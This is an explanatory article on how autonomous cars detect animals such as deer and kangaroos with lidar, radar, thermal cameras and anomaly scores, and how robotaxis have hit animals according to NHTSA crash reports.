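*FIR-based Future Trajectory Prediction in Nighttime Autonomous Driving* (Rahimpour, Fallahinia and colleagues, 2023) describes a predictor designed for animals. The team recorded 26,127 thermal images of deer from a Ford pickup on rural roads in Michigan at night. They criticised Volvo's large-animal detection for assuming that an animal moves normally. Deer make more sudden movements than pedestrians and don't follow traffic rules. Grass also hid the deer's legs in most of the recordings, so a camera would have no ground-contact point even when the deer was standing still.

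Their network used the deer's past positions, the motion of the pixels inside its box, the surrounding scene and the car's predicted movement. The table shows the error in the deer's predicted position after one second, on a normalised scale that does not convert directly into metres.

| Information used | Final error |
|---|---|
| Past positions only | 0.69 |
| Everything except pixel motion | 0.42 |
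| Everything except the car's predicted movement | 0.32 |
| Everything except the surrounding scene | 0.29 |
| Everything | 0.18 |

Leaving out pixel motion hurt the predictions most, so the movement of the deer's body probably helped the network anticipate where the deer would go. Many of the video networks discussed earlier barely used movement, but this one received it as a separate input. The error rose to 0.36 after two seconds and 0.52 after four.

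Rahimpour and colleagues trained and tested their network on deer from the same area, so their results don't show how it would handle a different gait. The network also needs two seconds of video before it makes a prediction, so it could help with a deer grazing in view beside the road, but not with a kangaroo that appears suddenly in front of the car.

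## Detecting an obstacle without recognising it

Class-agnostic detection means finding an obstacle without deciding what kind of thing it is. A car with this ability only has to establish that something solid is in its path and how far away it is, so it needs no label for a kangaroo. Several sensors and methods can do this, but each has trouble with different animals.

### Lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing laser echoes, so an animal's hop doesn't distort the measurement. Software often removes the road's echoes before looking for objects. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) noted in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* that this step depends heavily on its settings and misses many small objects. A hop may make the animal easier to detect, because an animal in the air should be easier to separate from the road than one standing on it.

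Small animals return few lidar echoes. Suppose the laser beams are 0.3 degrees apart vertically and 0.2 degrees apart horizontally. An animal 1.5 m tall and 1 m long returns at most about 33 echoes at 50 m and 8 at 100 m. A wallaby 0.9 m tall and 0.6 m long returns at most about 12 and 3 at the same distances.

Nekrasov and colleagues recorded objects such as a bucket and a computer monitor on real roads with a 128-beam lidar. A typical object returned fewer than 50 points. Their benchmark leaves out objects with very few points and anything more than 50 m away, but a car at 100 km/h needs about 55 m to stop.

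Software can also receive lidar echoes from an object and still report no obstacle. A network that must assign every point to a known class will mislabel an unknown object. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a network that labelled an armchair on the road as part of the road surface.

### Radar

Radar works in the dark and also measures range directly, but an animal reflects much less than a car. The power of an echo is proportional to σ/Z⁴, where Z is the range and σ measures how strongly the object reflects. A radar's maximum detection range is therefore proportional to the fourth root of σ. If a radar can detect a car at up to 200 m, it can detect an animal at up to 63 m if the animal reflects a hundredth as strongly as the car, and at up to 36 m if it reflects a thousandth as strongly.

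Weak echoes also take longer to confirm. *Combined Radar and Magnetometer Sensor Network with LoRa-Mediated Awareness* (2026) simulates roadside radars that warn drivers about wildlife. It gives the probability of detecting an animal within t seconds as 1 − exp(−κt), where κ is the detection rate per second. When κ is 0.30, the probability is 95% after 10 seconds, and the simulated animals forage near the road long enough for that delay to be acceptable. By the same formula, the probability is only 34% after 1.4 seconds, the time a car at 100 km/h takes to cover 40 m.

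Software may also discard the echo of an animal that the radar has detected. According to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021), radar can detect stationary objects well, but software often ignores them because the vehicle could otherwise brake unnecessarily for a bridge or overhead sign. The software is less likely to ignore objects that the radar has already detected moving.

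Radar measures speed only along the line between the car and the object. A kangaroo crossing at 11 m/s, 40 m ahead and 5 m to one side, has a speed of only about 1.4 m/s along that line, and directly in front of the car it has none. It can therefore look like a stationary object. If Volvo's software filtered out echoes from apparently stationary objects, the radar could have measured the right range to a hopping kangaroo without the car using it. That would explain why a car with radar made the mid-hop error, but Volvo has published nothing to confirm it.

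### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, so it needs no light and is well suited to detecting animals that cross at dusk. *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles* (2025) adds that camouflage doesn't hide an animal's heat and that some of the heat shows through moderate vegetation. Animals stand out best against a cool background, and less clearly against a road that has been in the sun all day.

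Thermal training data is scarce, so *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions* (2026) converts 514 ordinary animal photographs into thermal-like images and trains detectors on them. Ordinary photographs don't record temperature, so the warm areas in the converted images are guesses.

A single thermal camera has the same weakness in estimating range as any other single camera, because an animal in mid-hop still violates the assumption that it is touching the ground. The animal's shadow, which could help an ordinary camera, may not appear in the thermal image.

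### Occupancy maps

An occupancy map divides the space around the car into cells and estimates the probability that each contains something solid. The car then plans a path through the empty cells. It can avoid a wombat or a fallen branch without identifying it, because either one would fill cells on the map.

A simple map collects evidence over several scans to guard against noise. Suppose a cell starts at 50% and each echo from it triples the odds that it is occupied. The probability rises to 75% after one scan, 90% after two and 96% after three, so a threshold of 95% requires three scans. A kangaroo 1 m long moving at 11 m/s covers a 20 cm cell for only 0.11 seconds, which is about one scan for a lidar that scans ten times a second. The cells it crosses would never reach the threshold. To avoid this, the software has to move the evidence along with the animal, which requires an estimate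 of the animal's motion.

A hop causes another problem in a single-layer, top-down map. Laser beams can pass under an airborne animal and reach the road behind it, which counts as evidence that the cells below the animal are free. A map with several layers avoids this. Systems that fill the map from camera images alone have to infer depth, so a hop could make them place the animal in cells that are too far away.

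### Scene flow

Scene flow is an estimate of how far and in which direction each lidar point has moved between two scans. Software can group nearby points that move together and treat the group as an object, which applies the principle of common fate in three dimensions. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to predict motion this way without labels for types of object. The only distinction they made was between ground points and the rest, since moving things are mostly above the ground.

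Scene flow methods used to work badly on small objects, but the usual test, which averaged error over all points, hid this. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Scene Flow!*, Khatri, Vedder and colleagues (2024) found that one leading method had an average error of only 4.9 cm but captured less than 20% of pedestrians' motion. Pedestrians and cyclists made up under 1% of the points, so they hardly affected the average. The team proposed dividing the error by the object's speed and reporting each class separately. On that measure, 0 is perfect and 1 is the score for predicting no movement.

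The best method in their 2024 comparison had an error of 0.40 for pedestrians. In 2026, Wang, Nan and colleagues reported in *RVLoss* an error of 0.12 for a network trained on human labels and 0.24 for their own, which learned without labels. For an animal outside the labelled categories, 0.24 may be the relevant figure. The human labels are boxes around known kinds of object, so a network trained on them may learn to treat the movement of anything unboxed as background.

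Wang and colleagues' method for training their network assumes that points in a cluster mostly move together and that nothing moves vertically. A kangaroo's hop breaks both assumptions. Ignoring the rise causes little error, because a kangaroo that stays in the air for 0.27 seconds rises about 8 cm in the first tenth of a second, while at 11 m/s it travels 1.1 m horizontally. Its folding legs and swinging tail probably matter more, because they don't move rigidly with the body. The researchers acknowledge that their assumption of rigid movement may not hold for pedestrians.

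These scores cover only points within 35 m of the car, too short a distance for a car at 100 km/h to stop. The error was also nearly twice as high on nuScenes, whose lidar has fewer beams. Motion cannot reveal an animal that is standing still. *Motion-Refined DINOSAUR for Unsupervised Multi-Object Discovery* (2025) presents a method that learns to find objects in video from their movement. The method can also make the opposite error and include a car's shadow as part of the car, because the two move together.

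### Scoring how unusual a picture looks

Out-of-distribution detection scores how much an input differs from the training data, so that the system can flag unfamiliar inputs. In road scenes, the usual approach starts with a network that labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on, then gives each pixel an anomaly score.

The network first produces a raw score z for each class and converts these into probabilities p that add up to 1:

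p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_i)

The simplest anomaly score uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the most likely class:

S = 1 − max p_k

A pixel that is 98% likely to be road scores 0.02. The energy score uses the raw scores instead:

E = −ln Σ exp(z_i)

Suppose one pixel has raw scores of 12, 3 and 2, and another has 2, −7 and −8. The differences between classes are the same for both pixels, so their probabilities are too, and S is about 0.0002 for each. But the first pixel's energy is −12 and the second's is −2. A higher energy means that no class matches strongly, so the energy score can flag the second pixel where the softmax score cannot.

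Another kind of score measures distance in feature space. The network's internal features for an image region form a list of numbers x. For each known class, engineers calculate the average μ and the covariance matrix C, which records how much the features vary and vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the average for a known class, allowing for how much those features normally vary. With a single feature, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. The distance to the nearest class is the anomaly score. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) instead compared features with a database of normal driving scenes in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*. On simulated anomalies, the best version of their method performed about as well as the much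 larger GPT-4o.

### Results on road anomalies

*SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark by Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), contains 100 web images of street scenes with anomalies. An anomaly is anything outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes that most of these networks train on. In 59 of the images the only anomalies are animals, and the table gives results for those. The false-positive rate is the percentage of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the animal pixels.

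| Method | Average precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 25.2 | 75.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21.3 | 87.4 |
| Image resynthesis | 51.4 | 26.5 |
| Maximized entropy | 92.2 | 7.2 |

Image resynthesis rebuilds the picture from the network's labels and finds where the copy differs from the original. Maximized entropy trains the network on extra objects so that it spreads its probabilities evenly over the known classes when an object belongs to none of them. Methods of this kind commonly take their extra objects from COCO, which includes cows, horses and elephants, so the method's 92.2% score on animals may partly reflect familiarity with them. It scored 79.0% on unusual vehicles and 51.6% on other objects.

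Newer methods score much higher on the full set of 100 images. The table combines results from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) and *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which presents VL-Anomaly. RoadAnomaly is an older set of 60 images that includes animals, rocks and debris. Each cell gives average precision, then the false-positive rate.

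| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 71.4 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 / 2.0 | 88.5 / 7.4 |
| UEM (2025) | 95.6 / 4.7 | 92.9 / 9.0 |
| VL-Anomaly (2026) | 95.1 / 3.5 | 79.2 / 12.9 |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9 / 54.3 | 96.4 / 4.3 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 / 2.5 | 94.1 / 4.0 |

PixOOD has the highest precision on RoadAnomaly but flags more than half of the ordinary pixels on SegmentMeIfYouCan as anomalies, so a method that does well on one set of odd objects can do badly on a similar set. RoadAnomaly's labels are also public, which makes it easier to tune a method to them.

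In a 1,280 by 720 image from SegmentMeIfYouCan, a false-positive rate of 2.5% amounts to about 19,000 pixels, or roughly 15 times the area of the example kangaroo at 35 m. Chan and colleagues found that cracks, leaves, gravel and wet roads could cause false alarms, and He and colleagues found the same for sky and trees.

The animals also appear large in these pictures. The average anomaly in the SegmentMeIfYouCan set covers about 4% of the image, while the example kangaroo covers about 0.06%. All the methods Chan and colleagues tested did worse on smaller objects.

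The benchmarks also don't record how often an animal has its feet off the ground. Training data may even make a hopping kangaroo harder to detect, because in mid-hop it looks like a floating object. To train LARAD, Mu and colleagues pasted ordinary street objects onto the road in over 6,000 images, and human reviewers then removed implausible results, including floating objects.

Anomaly detection in lidar is at an earlier stage. Li and colleagues reached an average precision of 61.3% on the STU test set, more than ten times the previous best. They trained their network on artificial obstacles made by raising patches of the road surface in recorded scans, and these obstacles also have no gap beneath them.

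### A familiar animal at the wrong distance

An anomaly score measures how strange an object looks, but the car also has to locate the object. Suppose a carmaker adds thousands of kangaroo pictures to its training data, including many taken mid-hop. The network now assigns a probability of 0.98 to the correct label for a hopping kangaroo, so the softmax anomaly score is 0.02. If the car still estimates distance with the ground-contact rule, it places the animal at 56.9 m instead of 35 m, and the anomaly score is too low to flag the error.

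Better recognition can therefore remove the alarm without correcting the range estimate. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes a system that would do this by design. It looks for gaps in the area that a network has labelled as road, then compares each gap with descriptions of known objects using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If CLIP matches a gap to a known object with more than 80% confidence, the system sets the anomaly score to 0.05. This is a sensible way to remove false alarms about ordinary cars, but if "kangaroo" were on the list of known objects, a kangaroo would get the same low score at any height above the road.

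### Checking for impossible measurements

A physically implausible speed is another kind of warning. In the earlier example, the kangaroo appears to recede from the car at 84 m/s while the car moves forward at 25 m/s, so its apparent speed over the ground is 109 m/s, or about 390 km/h. Software can reject that speed without recognising the animal.

A speed limit for animals catches only large errors, though. With a limit of 20 m/s, an animal standing 40 m away could appear to move up to 4 m farther away in 0.2 seconds and still pass the check. The car covers 5 m in that time, so the true range is then 35 m, but the check accepts any range up to 39 m. With the camera 1.3 m above the road, it would miss feet less than about 13 cm off the ground. Checking every frame doesn't solve this, because at 30 frames a second a one-pixel error shifts the range by 1.2 m and creates a false speed of 36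 m/s, so even a motionless animal would fail.

If the car discards a measurement that fails a check, the tracker can lose the animal. A more cautious system would assume the animal is at the shorter of the plausible distances until the measurements agree again.

Comparing sensors is more direct. If lidar measures 35 m and the camera estimates 56.9 m, the gap is far too large to be ordinary measurement error. Agreement is weaker evidence that a distance is correct, because sensors can rely on the same assumption. A thermal camera and an ordinary camera at the same height, both using the ground-contact rule, would both estimate 56.9 m.

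Engineers can run similar comparisons on recorded drives to find failures without labelling the data. *Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation* (2024) classifies lidar points as moving or static twice, once with a network trained on human labels and once with scene flow learned without them. A disagreement points to a possible failure. Both methods use lidar, so they would not expose a camera's range error. But comparing camera ranges with lidar ranges over thousands of hours could have revealed the error with hopping kangaroos without anyone searching for it.

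### A vision-language model as a slower observer

Some hazards depend on context, such as working traffic lights on the back of a lorry. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) proposed running a vision-language model beside the main driving software once or twice a second. If the model flags an anomaly, a separate fail-safe system takes over.

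Runwal and colleagues used Cosmos-Reason1-7B, an Nvidia model for robotics, and cut its response time from about 25 seconds to half a second. They tested it on clips from practice material for the British driving theory test, giving it five frames from each five-second window. It flagged 51 of 66 hazardous windows, a recall of 77.3%. It also flagged 84 of 180 normal ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was only 37.8%. They set targets of at least 90% for recall and 80% for precision, and said the model must not be the only layer of safety.

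Compressing the model further, to 4-bit numbers, cut recall on video to 10.6%. On still pictures of road damage, the same compression had worked about as well as a milder one, so a test on still pictures would not have revealed the problem.

The windows started two seconds apart, so flagging 47% of normal windows would produce 840 false alarms an hour. The team suggested acting only after several alarms in a row, which would remove some of them but add seconds of delay. Stronger models would make fewer mistakes, but the system would still be too slow for a kangaroo that bounds out 40 m ahead, because at one frame a second the animal would appear in only one or two frames before the car reached it. This kind of observer is better suited to noticing kangaroos grazing on the verge and slowing the car in advance.

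### The cost of false alarms

A car that brakes for every unrecognised object will sometimes brake for a plastic bag, and a camera-based anomaly detector may also react to a shadow. Lidar can rule out the shadow because a shadow has no height, but a bag reflects the laser just as a wallaby does. Radar or a thermal camera may help, since a bag reflects radar weakly and has no body heat. Neither test is safe alone, because a small animal also reflects radar weakly and a rock has no body heat either.

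False alarms dominate because real emergencies are so rare. Suppose a car meets an animal that requires hard braking once in 1,000 hours of driving, and its detector catches 95% of them. The detector makes ten decisions a second and gives a false alarm once in 100,000. In 1,000 hours it makes 36 million decisions, which produce 360 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 correct ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

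0.95 / (0.95 + 360) = 0.26%

For half the alarms to be real, the detector could give a false alarm only about once in 38 million decisions.

Requiring three alarms in a row would remove nearly all the false ones if errors were independent from frame to frame, but a shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. The requirement also adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 m.

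Carmakers have often accepted missed obstacles to avoid false braking. For this reason, some radar software ignores stationary objects, and Uber's system delayed emergency braking by one second. Volvo requires the camera to confirm a pedestrian before the car brakes, which has a similar effect.

False alarms are easier to tolerate if the car slows down instead of making an emergency stop. Slowing from 100 to 80 km/h when it detects something it cannot identify cuts its braking distance from 55 m to about 35 m. Slowing for a plastic bag delays the driver by a few seconds, while an unnecessary emergency stop could cause a rear-end collision.

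## What collisions between automated cars and animals show

Self-driving taxis have hit dogs, cats, raccoons, a deer and a duck on American roads. In each case, the car may have failed to detect the animal, misjudged where it was or where it would go, or detected it too late to stop. The car may also have detected the animal in time but braked gently, because braking hard for a small animal can cause a crash with the vehicle behind.

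### Who writes the crash reports

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that occur within 30 seconds of an automated driving system being in use. The companies write the reports themselves. NHTSA warns in its *Summary Report Standing General Order ADS* that the reports may be incomplete or unverified, since a company must file by a deadline whether or not it has checked the facts.

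A typical report gives the car's speed, where the animal came from and which part of the car touched it. Few reports include what the software perceived, although companies sometimes publish this. After one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge from behind an SUV, and that it braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo's reports on animals contain much less detail, so sorting them by cause involves some guesswork.

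### When perfect perception would not have been enough

At 1:03 a.m. one night in May 2026, a Waymo car carrying a passenger hit a deer at 48 mph (77 km/h) in Burlingame, south of San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-15249* (2026), the deer ran into the road from the right and the car's front right side hit it. Waymo did not say whether the car detected the deer or braked. The stopping distance gives an idea of how much perfect perception could have helped.

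For a car with speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration a,

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

A car going 48 mph travels 21.5 m each second. Braking at 7 m/s², it stops in 33 m. If the system takes half a second to detect the deer and apply the brakes, the car travels another 11 m, for a total of 44 m. With the 1.2 seconds that Volvo assumed for a human driver, the total is 59 m.

A car at 48 mph covers 44 m in about two seconds, and a deer running at 10 m/s covers 20 m in the same time. To stop before reaching the deer, the car would have had to detect it 20 m to the side of its path and predict that it would run into the road. If the car had done this only when the deer was 10 m from its path, it would still have hit the deer at about 39 mph. At 5 m, it would have hit the deer just as the brakes came on. The deer predictor that Rahimpour and colleagues built needs two seconds of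 video before its first prediction, which would use up all the available time.

Steering needs less room. A car that accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² moves over by a metre in 0.7 seconds. At this speed, it travels 15 m in that time, plus the 11 m for reaction. But a metre may not be enough to miss a running deer, and the next lane may be occupied.

Waymo cars have hit raccoons that ran in front of them. In January 2026, a car with a test driver aboard slowed for a raccoon on a Texas freeway but still hit it, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13663* (2026), which gives a speed of 49 mph. In May 2024, another test driver took over from the software shortly before the car hit a raccoon at 61 mph, according to NHTSA's *Report 30531-7966* (2024).

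At lower speeds, the usual problem is that something hides the animal. In May 2023, a Waymo car with a test driver hit and killed a small dog in San Francisco. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-5762* (2023), Waymo gave the speed as 23 mph and wrote only that the dog ran into the street in front of the car. Guzman (2023) reported in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’* that Waymo's initial review found the system had correctly identified the dog but "was not able to avoid contact". The dog had run out from behind a parked vehicle, and the test driver had not been able to see it.

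Waymo then reconstructed the collision in a simulation, replacing its software with a model of a human driver who is always attentive and never tired. It concluded that the collision was unavoidable. Waymo had an interest in clearing its own car, but the conclusion is plausible. If the dog ran at 5 m/s and came into view 1.5 m from the car's path, it would have reached that path 0.3 seconds later, when the car had travelled only 3 m.

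Several other animals came from behind vehicles:

- In August 2024, a small dog ran out between two parked cars. The Waymo braked heavily, and its front tyre touched the dog just as the car was stopping (NHTSA's *Report 30270-8632* (2024)).
- In January 2025, an animal came through a gap in a queue of stopped traffic in Tempe, Arizona, while a Waymo was passing the queue at 21 mph (NHTSA's *Report 30270-9822* (2025)).
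- In May 2025, an animal emerged in front of a parked vehicle in Phoenix as a Waymo was moving back into the lane after passing it (NHTSA's *Report 30270-10957* (2025)).
- In September 2025, the same thing happened on a narrow street in Austin with cars parked on both sides (NHTSA's *Report 30270-11698* (2025)).
- In June 2026, a dog trailing a leash ran out between parked cars in San Francisco. The Waymo slowed and steered left, but the dog kept running and hit its front right side (NHTSA's *Report 30270-15403* (2026)).

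A better detector would not have helped while the animals were out of sight, but driving more slowly past the parked cars might have. Under the same assumptions as for the deer, a car needs 11 m to stop from 21 mph and less than 4 m from 10 mph.

The table applies those assumptions to five of the collisions. The last column shows how early the car would have had to detect the animal and recognise the danger, measured as time before reaching it.

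| Collision | Reported speed | Distance to stop | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leashed dog, June 2026 | 16 mph | 7 m | 1.0 s |
| Dog, May 2023 | 23 mph | 13 m | 1.2 s |
| Deer, May 2026 | 48 mph | 44 m | 2.0 s |
| Raccoon, January 2026 | 49 mph | 45 m | 2.1 s |
| Raccoon, May 2024 | 61 mph | 67 m | 2.4 s |

Each report gives a single speed, and it is often unclear whether the car had already slowed. If 48 mph was the speed after braking, the car had been going faster and needed even more room to stop.

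### Misjudging where a dog will run

A Tesla robotaxi hit a dog in Austin in September 2025. Tesla at first withheld its description of the collision, so TechSpot's *Tesla robotaxis crashing more often than human drivers* could report only that the car had hit an animal at 27 mph. Tesla released the description in March 2026 in an updated filing, NHTSA's *Report 13781-11787* (2026). The dog ran into an intersection from the right in the early afternoon. The car slowed and steered left, then slowed further as the dog ran towards its lane. The dog hit the bottom of the front right bumper, which pushed it into the path of a van. The dog was last seen running, apparently able to move normally.

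The car had clearly responded, so it had detected the dog. A car can stop from 27 mph in about 16 m. Tesla did not report how far away the dog was or how hard the car braked, so the car may have had too little room, predicted that the dog would stop, or braked gently by design.

Both this car and the Waymo that hit the leashed dog steered left, away from where the dog was but in the direction it was running. Steering that way helps if the dog stops or turns back. If it keeps running, steering right to pass behind it may work better, although the Waymo had parked cars on that side. The choice depends on predicting the dog's path, which may change because of the car. Scott Moura, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, made this point to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2025) when discussing the death of a cat.

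### The cat under a stopped car

KitKat was a cat who lived in a shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Late on 27 October 2025, a Waymo car ran him over as it pulled away from the kerb at about 5 mph. In its first statement, reprinted in InsideEVs' *‘Folks on the Sidewalk Started Yelling’*, Waymo said that "a nearby cat darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Two witnesses told Mission Local that KitKat had stood in front of the car for about seven seconds before moving beneath it.

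Waymo's later account, in NHTSA's *Report 30270-12070* (2025), is closer to what the witnesses described. While passengers were boarding, the cat sat down partly under the front right corner of the car. A pedestrian crouched and reached for him, and he moved farther under it. The pedestrian stepped back, the car drove off, and its rear right tyre hit the cat.

Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, told Mission Local that the car had almost certainly detected KitKat while he was in front of it. She said robotaxis "don't have a memory" and blamed a lack of object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. A person who saw a cat go under a car would check before driving away.

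Tracking software normally keeps an animal's track for a second or so after losing sight of it, but that is too short when the car is standing at the kerb. Engineers could write a rule to treat the animal as still under the car if its track ends at the car's edge and nothing comes out on another side. The car has no sensors underneath to check, because they would quickly get dirty.

Cummings called the accident "100 percent foreseeable". In 2023, a robotaxi from another company, Cruise, had dragged a woman pinned beneath it 20 feet (6 m). Moura also connected the two cases, since neither car could detect what was underneath it. The industry therefore knew about this problem before KitKat died, though Waymo may not have considered a cat going under a car during a pickup.

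### Animals lying in the road

The collisions that look most like detection failures involve animals that were not moving. In March 2026, a car from the company Avride killed a duck in Austin at 8:07 a.m., in clear weather, with a test driver aboard. Avride wrote in NHTSA's *Report 31101-14654* (2026) that the car approached a duck lying in the road and "proceeded straight ahead". The car was travelling at 15 mph and could have stopped in less than 7 m.

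An Avride self-driving car ran over a duck, and a witness wrote that it "didn't slow down or hesitate at all", according to *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026). The witness also accused the car of running a stop sign, but Avride checked the car's data and denied this. The company temporarily kept its cars off the roads around the lake where the duck had lived.

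One morning in October 2024, a Waymo hit a small dog at 31 mph. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Report 30270-9177* (2024) that another vehicle had apparently already hit the dog, which was lying in the road. If that vehicle was just ahead, it may have hidden the dog until the Waymo was too close to stop.

Avride and Waymo did not publish enough to establish why their cars hit the animals, though darkness does not explain either collision. Software that removes the road surface from lidar data can also remove a low object, and a detector trained mainly on standing animals may not recognise one lying down. The cars may also have detected something and classified it as harmless debris.

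A collision in San Francisco on 30 November 2025, in which a Waymo hit a dog, is even harder to classify. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-13270* (2025), Waymo gives the car's speed as 20 mph and places the dog in the car's lane, but does not describe how the dog got there or whether the car braked. In KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*, a passenger estimated that the dog weighed 20 to 30 pounds (9 to 14 kg) and said that the car drove on while his family screamed and he tapped the screen to try to stop it. The owners reportedly had the dog put down. The passenger doubted that a human driver would have avoided the dog, but thought a human would have reacted to the bump.

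### The cost of braking for a small animal

In May 2025, a Waymo braked for a cat that crossed its lane in Paradise Valley, Arizona. The car touched the cat before stopping, and the cat ran away. An SUV then hit the Waymo from behind, and another car hit the SUV and a fourth vehicle that had stopped beside it. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-10695* (2025), all the vehicles were damaged and at least one airbag went off, but nobody reported an injury. The Waymo had detected a real animal, but braking for it still caused a crash that could have hurt people.

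An engineer might reasonably limit braking for a cat when another vehicle is close behind, but allow full braking for a deer, because hitting a deer can injure the people in the car. The software would then have to estimate the animal's size reliably, and it could fail to do so if it misjudged the distance to an animal in mid-hop.

Several reports state that the car "slowed" but not how hard it braked, so gentle braking may have been deliberate in some of these cases. The January 2026 collision with a raccoon is one possible example, but at 49 mph the car may not have had time to do more.

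### How often robotaxis hit animals

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed NHTSA's data from July 2021 to June 2025. Of 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles, 21 were forward impacts with a "pedestrian / animal". This figure is the closest to an official count of animal collisions, but it combines people with animals and leaves out animals that ran into the side of a car.

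Counting from the raw file can also produce errors. The file lists the Paradise Valley crash as a collision with an SUV, so a search for "Animal" would miss it. Transdev, which supplies Waymo's test drivers, filed a duplicate report on the May 2024 raccoon collision, so a simple count would include it twice.

The No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog* counted at least 14 Waymo collisions with animals between mid-2021 and late 2025, five of which killed the animal. Waymo's cars had driven about 170 million miles by December 2025, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. That is roughly one reported collision every 12 million miles.

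A newer count gives a lower rate. Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), which reprints a Daily Mail story, found at least nine such collisions in NHTSA's data from July 2025 to July 2026. If Waymo averaged 4 million miles a week, its pace around the end of 2025, it drove about 225 million miles in those 13 months, or about one collision per 25 million miles. The lower rate could be due to chance, since the numbers are so small, or to NHTSA raising its threshold for reporting minor crashes in June 2025.

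Human drivers in the United States probably hit more than a million animals a year, according to Mission Local. They drive a little over 3 trillion miles a year, so they hit about one animal every 3 million miles. Human drivers cover many more miles on rural roads, where deer are common, and the million is a loose estimate that includes unreported collisions, so comparing this rate with Waymo's doesn't show that Waymo is several times better at avoiding animals.

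*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) makes a more careful comparison, but it covers crashes in general and has no separate category for animals. The study used about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and, based on each crash description, counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Its rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85% lower, based on only four crashes. No similar calculation is possible for Tesla or Avride, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That summary comes from IIHS, the insurers' research institute that ran the study.

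Small collisions may also be missing altogether. If a 2,200 kg car hits a 5 kg cat at 35 mph, it slows by less than 0.1 mph, which could easily look like a bump in the road in its sensor data. Waymo (2025) judged that three collisions with small animals had each changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph. In one of them, a cat in Phoenix ran in front of a car travelling at 35 mph and made contact with its rear side, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-8120* (2024). A company can report only the collisions it learns about, and a driverless car may have no one aboard to notice one.

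### Tesla's cameras and grey kittens

On 3 October 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced that the company's robotaxis in Austin would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. He gave pets as the main reason for not running later: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark." Potter explained in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that Tesla relies on cameras, which need light and contrast to separate an animal from the road. NHTSA is investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes involving the company's driver-assistance system in poor visibility.

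Musk argued that cameras can see very well in the dark when the software counts photons, that is, uses the raw amount of light reaching each pixel. This can help when a kitten is slightly lighter or darker than the road. If both reflect the same amount of light, the software can't tell them apart by measuring the light more exactly and has to use texture, shadow or movement.

The kitten is also small. A car at 30 mph needs about 20 m to stop, and at that distance a kitten 15 cm tall spans about 8 pixels in the example camera's image. Lidar doesn't depend on street lighting, but with the beam spacing used earlier it would receive only about five echoes from a kitten 25 cm long.

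About a week after his post, Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" and promoted a Tesla update for detecting animals at night (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*). According to Ghanamma, he said Tesla had solved the problem but gave no data or release date.

Tesla reported one animal collision in the period when Waymo reported at least nine, but Tesla's fleet was much smaller and a safety monitor was in the car. Tesla's service was also mostly closed between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m., when five of these seven Waymo collisions happened: the deer, the raccoon of January 2026, the leashed dog, KitKat, the dog of November 2025, the animal in Austin, and a domestic animal that a car hit in Los Angeles one afternoon despite slowing, described in NHTSA's *Report 30270-15002* (2026).

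### What this record can reveal about kangaroos

NHTSA's file covers American roads, so it does not include collisions with kangaroos in Australia. Dogs and deer also leave the ground when they gallop, but the reports on them contain no range estimates that could reveal an error like the one Volvo described. Such an error is less likely in Waymo's cars because they have lidar.

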